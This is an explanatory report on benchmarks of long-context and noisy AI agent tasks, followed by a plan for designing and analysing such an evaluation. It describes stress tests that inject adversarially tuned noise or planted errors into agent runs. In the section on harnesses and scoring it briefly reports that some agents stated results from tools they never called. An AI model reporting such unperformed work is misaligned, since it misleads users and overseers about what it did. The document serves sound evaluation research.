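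The contrast fits the earlier evidence on self-correction. The model that made the mistakes also writes the summary, while GPT-5 is a separate model reviewing the work. A buyer with a weaker model might do better paying for a stronger one to check its work than for more rounds.

### Adding noise to the agent's work

Another group of tests adds misleading or irrelevant material to ordinary tasks. The material's position determines whether the agent can make the problem worse.

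| Test | Where the noise is | Does the agent act after reading it? |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHaystack | Earlier tasks in a pre-written conversation | Only to make the tool calls for one final request |
| NoisyBench | Documents, chat history or lookalike text before the question | In some of the tests |
| AgentNoiseBench | The user's messages and the tools' results during the task | Yes, throughout |

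*ToolHaystack* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses prewritten conversations in which a user and an assistant have already dealt with several unrelated tasks. The user then makes a request that depends on one or more of those tasks, such as cancelling the reservation for a birthday. The model has to choose the right tool from five and fill in details from earlier in the conversation. Sometimes a detail has since changed, or the user never gave it, and the model should notice.

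GPT-4o got 83.3% of its tool calls right in short conversations without distractions and 35.9% in the long ones. GPT-4.5 Preview, the best of the 15 models reported, got 42.1% in the long ones. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 32% as the number of irrelevant earlier tasks grew from 1 to 20. The models' ranking in the short conversations did not predict their ranking in the long ones (rank correlation −0.13). Three models trained specially to call tools did respectably in the short conversations but scored zero on every long one with a missing detail.

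The input Kwak and colleagues use is fixed, like the logs in AgentLongBench, even though it looks like an agent's history. They can therefore show that old tasks distract a model, but not whether the model would have created the same confusion itself.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, which adds noise to 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. The noise comes before the question and is either random documents, unrelated conversations between other users and a chatbot, or text that a language model wrote to look relevant without helping. The text written to look relevant usually hurt performance the most.

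The paper's headline drop of up to 80% comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on an unusual average. Lee and colleagues combine the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one customer-service dataset. With an ordinary average, its overall drop would be 45%. With lookalike text, the four large models' harmonic means fell by 30% to 38%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 38% loss would be 29% with an ordinary average.

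NoisyBench also offers the most direct evidence on whether agents amplify noise. It compares models running alone with the same models in an agent harness that has tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better on clean inputs but worse with any of the three kinds of noise. The paper suggests that agents trust tool results too much, that plans carry a wrong idea forward, and that noise prompts more searches, which bring in more irrelevant text. It does not test these explanations separately, and it shows the comparison in a chart without exact scores.

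*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise while the agent is working. A user may contradict an earlier instruction or wander off the subject, and a tool may fail or return incomplete or false results. A language model writes the noise, following a prompt that the researchers tuned to harm a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. They then used this prompt for every model. The benchmark is therefore a stress test, and everyday noise may do less damage.

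Across 24 models, noise lowered success rates by 20.8% on average, and noise from tools did more harm than noise from users. On τ²-Bench, in which the agent helps a simulated customer, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 81% of tasks without noise, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a confused user means, but it can only find out what is in a database through its tools. Failed tool calls were the most damaging kind of tool noise. They did more harm than irrelevant text, the kind that long-context tests usually measure.

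In AgentNoiseBench, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the start or end. Agents therefore don't seem to repair their mistakes at a steady rate, because later noise would then do more damage by leaving less time to recover. The researchers suggest that agents are cautious at first and have few choices left at the end, while in the middle they act confidently on whatever is in their context. AgentNoiseBench doesn't compare these results with the same noise in a single pass, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from the agent's own later steps.

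Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models tend to explain noise away and that reasoning gives no general protection. They base the first claim on reading trajectories, and it seems plausible. Lee and colleagues likewise found that, with lookalike text in the prompt, a model's longer answers to a question were correct less often than its shorter ones. The τ²-Bench scores are more favorable to reasoning than the second claim suggests. Of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, five kept a larger share of their score under tool noise when they reasoned, and the other two kept only slightly less.

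### How long the numbers last

The newest models in these tests, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are from late 2025, and those in ToolHaystack are from early 2025 or before. Static retrieval has improved greatly since then, as GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores show. Those scores don't measure how much agents have improved, but current agents may fail fewer than the two-thirds of LOCA-bench's tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 failed at 128,000 tokens.

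Even at the time, a model with a low score could still be useful for long jobs. GPT-5.2 completed only 21.3% of the tasks in LOCA-bench's largest environments. But a January 2026 report on long-running coding by the makers of the coding tool Cursor, cited by Zeng and colleagues, found that the same model tended to stay on track. A spreadsheet with one wrong date gets no credit in LOCA-bench, whereas an agent working on a coding project can run the project's tests, find the mistake and fix it.

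Some of these designs will also stay useful longer than others as models improve. ToolHaystack's conversations average 32 turns, so a tester would need to write longer ones once models handle those easily. With LOCA-bench, the tester can generate a larger environment and keep the same tasks. General AgentBench can take larger budgets, but its cost grows quickly. General AgentBench estimates that its forced-continuation experiments cost about $24,000 for five models.

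### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Suitable design | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model read an agent's log? | Questions about a log that a program made (AgentLongBench) | The model's own mistakes never enter the log |
| Can it use details from earlier tasks in a long conversation? | One request after a pre-written conversation (ToolHaystack) | The model did not write the earlier replies |
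| Can the agent still finish the job when there is more data? | A live task in a growing environment (LOCA-bench) | More data can also mean more work |
| Which harness suits this model? | The same live tasks with different harnesses (LOCA-bench) | Some harnesses keep the data out of the context, so the score no longer shows how well the model handles long inputs |
| Does further work help or do harm? | Forced continuation to a token budget (General AgentBench) | Most agents may stop when they are ready |
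| Does working as an agent make noise more harmful? | The same noisy questions with and without an agent harness (NoisyBench) | The noise is there before the agent starts |
| Can the agent cope with faulty tools and confusing users? | Noise during a live task (AgentNoiseBench) | The noise is deliberately severe, and there is no single-pass comparison |

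## Designing and reporting an evaluation that would expose the gap

A small team can extend HaystackCraft, whose code is public, to test whether models with similar retrieval scores hold up equally well over several rounds. The plan below uses the same questions for every model, changes one suspected cause at a time, and costs less than $1,000 for a model priced like GPT-5.

### Choose models that look alike

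The evaluation would start with two to four models whose static scores are within about three points of each other. If their performance diverges over several rounds, the reason is unlikely to be a difference in how well they read a fixed text. The static scores should not be near 100, where models of quite different ability can tie.

When two models get close scores, the match is partly luck. Models with true success rates of 72% and 78% will sometimes both score 75% on a short test. A team that picks them because their scores match will probably see a gap on the next test, even if extra rounds don't hurt performance. It is safer to choose the models with one set of questions, test them on another, and include single-round runs in the main test.

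### Vary length and rounds together

The evaluation would combine three inputs (the needles alone, 16,000 tokens and 128,000 tokens) with three ways of working (one round, three forced rounds, and up to three rounds with freedom to stop), for a total of nine conditions.

The single-round and needles-only runs separate the harm caused by noise from the harm caused by extra rounds. The middle length shows whether losses build up gradually or appear only in long inputs. A team with a small budget can drop the middle length and the needles-only runs with free stopping, which leaves five conditions.

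Forcing a model to continue for more rounds shows how much damage the extra work does, while letting it choose when to stop is closer to how most agents work. A model that can choose when to stop may score well only because it rarely used a second round, so the team should also report how many rounds each model took.

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it also helps to mix runs from the different conditions over the same few days instead of finishing one condition before starting the next.

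### Change one thing at a time

If a model does lose points over the rounds, four further comparisons can help explain why:

| Change | Compare with | A difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Show the original question in the final prompt | Only the rewritten question | Query drift |
| Give the model another model's notes and last query | Its own notes and last query | A problem with writing notes or queries |
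| Put a false statement in the first note | A harmless rewording of that note | Slow repair |
| Leave out any needle that the search misses | Needles always included | Poor searching |

For the first two changes, the team only needs to rerun the final round from saved trajectories, with the same articles as before.

Swapping histories between two models shows whether a failure comes from how a model writes notes or how it reads them. If model A does badly with its own notes but well with model B's, and B also does badly with A's notes, then A's notes are the problem. If A does badly whoever wrote the notes, the problem is more likely to be in how A reads them.

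Planting errors gives every model the same mistake to repair. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) did this with tool calls. After an agent wrote its first call, the software replaced one detail with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, and let the agent continue. Across seven models and 1,085 pairs of runs, 52.4% of final answers were wrong without the change and 74.5% were wrong with it.

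In HaystackCraft, the false statement could be that John Dury died in Edinburgh, with the article that contradicts it still in the haystack. The harmless rewording matters because almost any edit changes some answers by chance. Planting some errors just before the final round and others earlier also helps. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark of errors in tool use, similarly distinguishes recent errors from those that have spread over several rounds.

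### Fix the harness and check the scoring

The same model can score very differently depending on its harness, the software around it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. It solved 63.5% of the tasks in one and 34.9% in the other. A team should therefore use one harness for the whole comparison and publish the harness code, prompts, search settings, document version, token limits, trajectories and the rule for cutting text that doesn't fit.

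Reading some trajectories before the main run can save a lot of work. In Gurram's harness, when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the software accepted the answer without running the tool. This was a major reason some agents reported results from tools they had never used, in up to 42.5% of runs for one model.

The scoring method can hide an effect. When a panel of three language models scored Gurram's planted-error pairs, the measured rise in wrong answers was 2.5 points instead of 22. The judges had only descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they could not recognise a wrong temperature. Human annotators with the same descriptions agreed closely with one another but still made mistakes. In 18 cases, they disagreed with a program that checked answers against the tools' real output. The program was right in 16 of these, and the other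 two were unclear.

HaystackCraft has answer keys, so a language model judge only has to decide whether each answer matches the key. A person should check about 100 of its decisions without knowing which model or condition produced each answer.

### What to measure

Let *S*(*L*, *T*) be the score at input length *L* after *T* forced rounds, with *L* = 0 for the needles alone. Round retention is then *S*(*L*, 3)/*S*(*L*, 1). The interaction of length and rounds is

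[*S*(*L*, 1) − *S*(*L*, 3)] − [*S*(0, 1) − *S*(0, 3)],

which is the number of points lost to extra rounds in a long input minus the number lost on the needles alone. A positive value means that noise makes the rounds more harmful. It is worth giving retention at both lengths as well, because a weak model has fewer points to lose.

The share of planted errors that a model repairs should be calculated only over the questions it gets right after the harmless rewording. The numerator is the number of these that it also gets right after the false statement. This leaves out questions it would have missed anyway.

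The team also has to decide beforehand what counts as a repair. *When to Intervene?* defines, for each error, the visible state that would show the problem was gone. Of the 725 errors that agents in that study recovered from, 172 had no identifiable point at which the agent noticed its mistake, so counting only explicit corrections would have missed almost a quarter of them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that the right response to a tool error depends on the error. An agent should try again after a dropped connection, but after a permission denial it should stop and tell the user.

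Recovery rates on natural errors are harder to compare across models because each model makes its own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, three models doing the same computer tasks recovered from between 46% and 66% of their errors, but the model with the best rate may have made errors that were easier to recover from. Planted errors can be the same for every model, though a model may find them easier to catch than its own. Reporting recovery rates for both kinds is more informative than reporting either alone.

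An evaluation can measure query drift by showing people the original question and the rewritten one, and asking whether a correct answer to the rewritten question would also answer the original. For the Luahoko question, "What continent is Tonga located in?" passes despite very different wording, while "Is Tonga in Oceania?" fails because its correct answer, "Yes", doesn't answer the original question. The drift rate is the share of final questions that fail.

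A team can measure abandoned answers with separate runs in which the model gives a provisional answer after every round. The abandonment rate is the share of correct first-round answers that are wrong by the end. The rescue rate is the share of wrong first-round answers that are right by the end. These rates closely resemble *e* and *r* in the repair-rate model, but are measured over a whole run. The team should also run the single-round test twice, since some correct answers will turn wrong on a simple repeat.

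### How many questions

Because every condition uses the same questions, the team can compare conditions question by question. If a share *q* of the questions get different marks in two conditions, and the scores differ by *d*, the standard error of the difference is

√[(*q* − *d*²)/*n*].

For a 10-point difference with 30% of the questions marked differently, the standard error is 5.4 points with 100 questions and 2.7 with 400. With 100 questions, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 21, so the team couldn't rule out a difference of zero.

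An interaction is a difference between two differences. If those are independent and equally noisy, the variance doubles, and so does the number of questions needed. The same applies when asking whether one model loses more to extra rounds than another. This table shows how many questions give an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, if 30% of the marks differ in each comparison:

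| Size of effect | One difference | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 930 | 1,870 |
| 10 points | 230 | 455 |
| 20 points | 50 | 100 |

The 100 questions that Li and colleagues used in their multi-round tests are therefore about enough to detect a 20-point interaction, and all 500 HaystackCraft questions would be enough for a 10-point one. The 30% is only an assumption, and a pilot with 50 questions would give a better figure. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does such calculations and can allow for questions that are hard for both models.

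If five questions depend on the same article, a model that misreads it may get all five wrong, so they provide less evidence than five questions about different articles. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. For HaystackCraft, the team can bootstrap by resampling whole groups of related questions, keeping each group's results from all conditions together.

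The team should name one main comparison before it sees any results. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. *evalci* can correct for this, but only if the team enters every comparison it made.

The team can also check the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. If two sets of runs from the same model appear to differ, the team should look for a fault in the analysis before comparing anything else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the real ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

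### Run some questions more than once

Bjarnason and his co-authors measured how much an agent's score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three open models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, so a two-point lead from a single run could easily be luck.

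Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs repeatable. Two Qwen3-32B runs at that setting began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. A temperature of zero also cut another model's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness, so an evaluation at that setting may test an agent that nobody would use.

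On 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points. With that much variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. With 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be √5 times as large, or about 3.4 points. Their calculation covers only variation between runs, so the nine runs can help show whether one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not whether it would be better on new ones.

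Miller's formula includes both sources of error. The number of questions needed to detect a difference *δ* is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K* + *σ*²_B/*K*)/*δ*².

Here *ω*² is how much the true difference between models A and B varies from question to question, *σ*² is each model's variance between runs on the same question, and *K* is the number of runs per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing *K* from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Using the same total number of runs on 1,980 different questions, once each, would lower it to about 4.

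New questions are therefore more useful than repeats if the team can get them. Repeats can still show whether a model fails the same questions every time. One of Bjarnason's agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. A reasonable compromise is to run every question once and a random 100 questions five times.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) suggests reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. A value near 1 means the model succeeds and fails on the same questions each time, while a value near 0 means chance largely determines which ones it gets right. Both of Bjarnason's harnesses kept the full history without summarising it, so an agent that rewrites its own notes may well be less consistent than the ones in these experiments.

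### What it costs

The cheapest approach is to work in stages and stop when the answer is clear. These estimates use Li and colleagues' GPT-5 prices from General AgentBench, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. They assume 2,000 output tokens per call, 3,000 tokens of needles, and an average of two rounds when the model can stop.

| Stage | What the team runs | Cost per model |
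|---|---|---|
| Static screen | 200 other questions, one round at 128,000 tokens | $36 |
| Small crossed test | 100 questions, five conditions | $120 |
| Causes | The same 100 questions, four changes | $160 |
| Larger crossed test | The other 400 questions, five conditions | $470 |
| Full agent task | 100 tasks | $70 |

Four of the five conditions combine one round or three forced rounds with either the needles alone or a 128,000-token context. The fifth uses the 128,000-token context and lets the model decide when to stop. The small test would usually detect a 20-point interaction between rounds and context length. If it finds nothing that large, and a smaller effect wouldn't change the decision, the team can go straight to the agent task. If the team continues this test, it should base its main result on the 400 new questions, because a team that continues only after a promising first result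 will tend to overestimate the effect if it includes that result.

The last row comes from General AgentBench, where one pass through 496 tasks cost an estimated $342 with GPT-5, or 69 cents a task, and $2,772 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about eight times as much. With Qwen3-Next, a normal pass cost $57, and the runs that forced the agent to keep working cost $1,985 across all the budgets. These estimates exclude discounts for repeated input, and prices have changed since, so a team should recalculate them and set a spending limit for each run.

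### An invented example

Suppose a team tests two imaginary models, X and Y, which scored 74 and 75 on the static screen. These are their scores on the 400 questions of the larger test:

| Condition | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Needles alone, one round | 82 | 83 |
| Needles alone, three rounds | 78 | 60 |
| 128,000 tokens, one round | 73 | 74 |
| 128,000 tokens, three rounds | 62 | 51 |
| 128,000 tokens, free to stop | 72 | 70 |

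The team mainly compares how much each model loses over three rounds at 128,000 tokens. X loses 11 points (a retention of 0.85) and Y loses 23 (0.69). The difference is 12 points with a standard error of 3.8, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.5 to 19.5 and excludes zero.

Noise does not seem to be the reason. Y also loses 23 points on the needles alone, so its interaction is zero, give or take 7 points. X has an interaction of 7 points, but this is only weak evidence because the interval almost reaches zero and this was not the main comparison.

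The team then reruns the final round with the original question restored. Y rises from 51 to 66 and X from 62 to 64. Reviewers check 100 final questions from each model and find that 28 of Y's and 5 of X's have drifted from the original. Y scores 61 when given X's notes and last query, and X scores 53 when given Y's. The scores depend much more on which model wrote the history than on which one read it.

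The models repair planted errors at about the same rate, 30 of 63 for X and 24 of 52 for Y. The difference between these rates has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the true rates could still differ considerably.

Finally, the team tests both models on 100 tasks from its own work, in a harness that always shows the user's request. X completes 58 and Y completes 56. The interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 13 points, so this test neither confirms nor rules out a moderate gap.

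The team could fairly report that Y rewrites questions badly when it has to continue, and that this lowers its score by about 15 points over three rounds. X is the better choice for a system that passes rewritten requests from one agent to another. If the system can show the original request at every step, doing so is simpler than changing models, and the team can then choose between X and Y on price. The result applies to questions about Wikipedia over three rounds and doesn't show what would happen after forty.

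### Easy mistakes in reading the results

- **"Y collapsed over three rounds, so it will collapse in our product."** The forced rounds made Y continue after it had an answer. When it could stop, it scored 70.
- **"The interaction is zero, so extra rounds are harmless."** Y's interaction was zero and it lost 23 points. Zero means only that the rounds cost as much without noise as with it.
- **"There was no significant difference, so the models are equally good."** The test may have been too small. To claim that two models are equivalent, a team has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval is smaller than that.
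- **"One of its four attempts is usually right, so we can run it four times."** Someone still has to pick the right attempt. In General AgentBench, at least one of Qwen3-Next's four attempts was correct on 31% of search tasks. When the model compared its attempts in pairs and chose one, it was correct on 25%.
- **"It repaired half of the planted errors, so it will repair half of its own."** Planted errors may be easier to repair than natural ones, as Tsui's results suggest.
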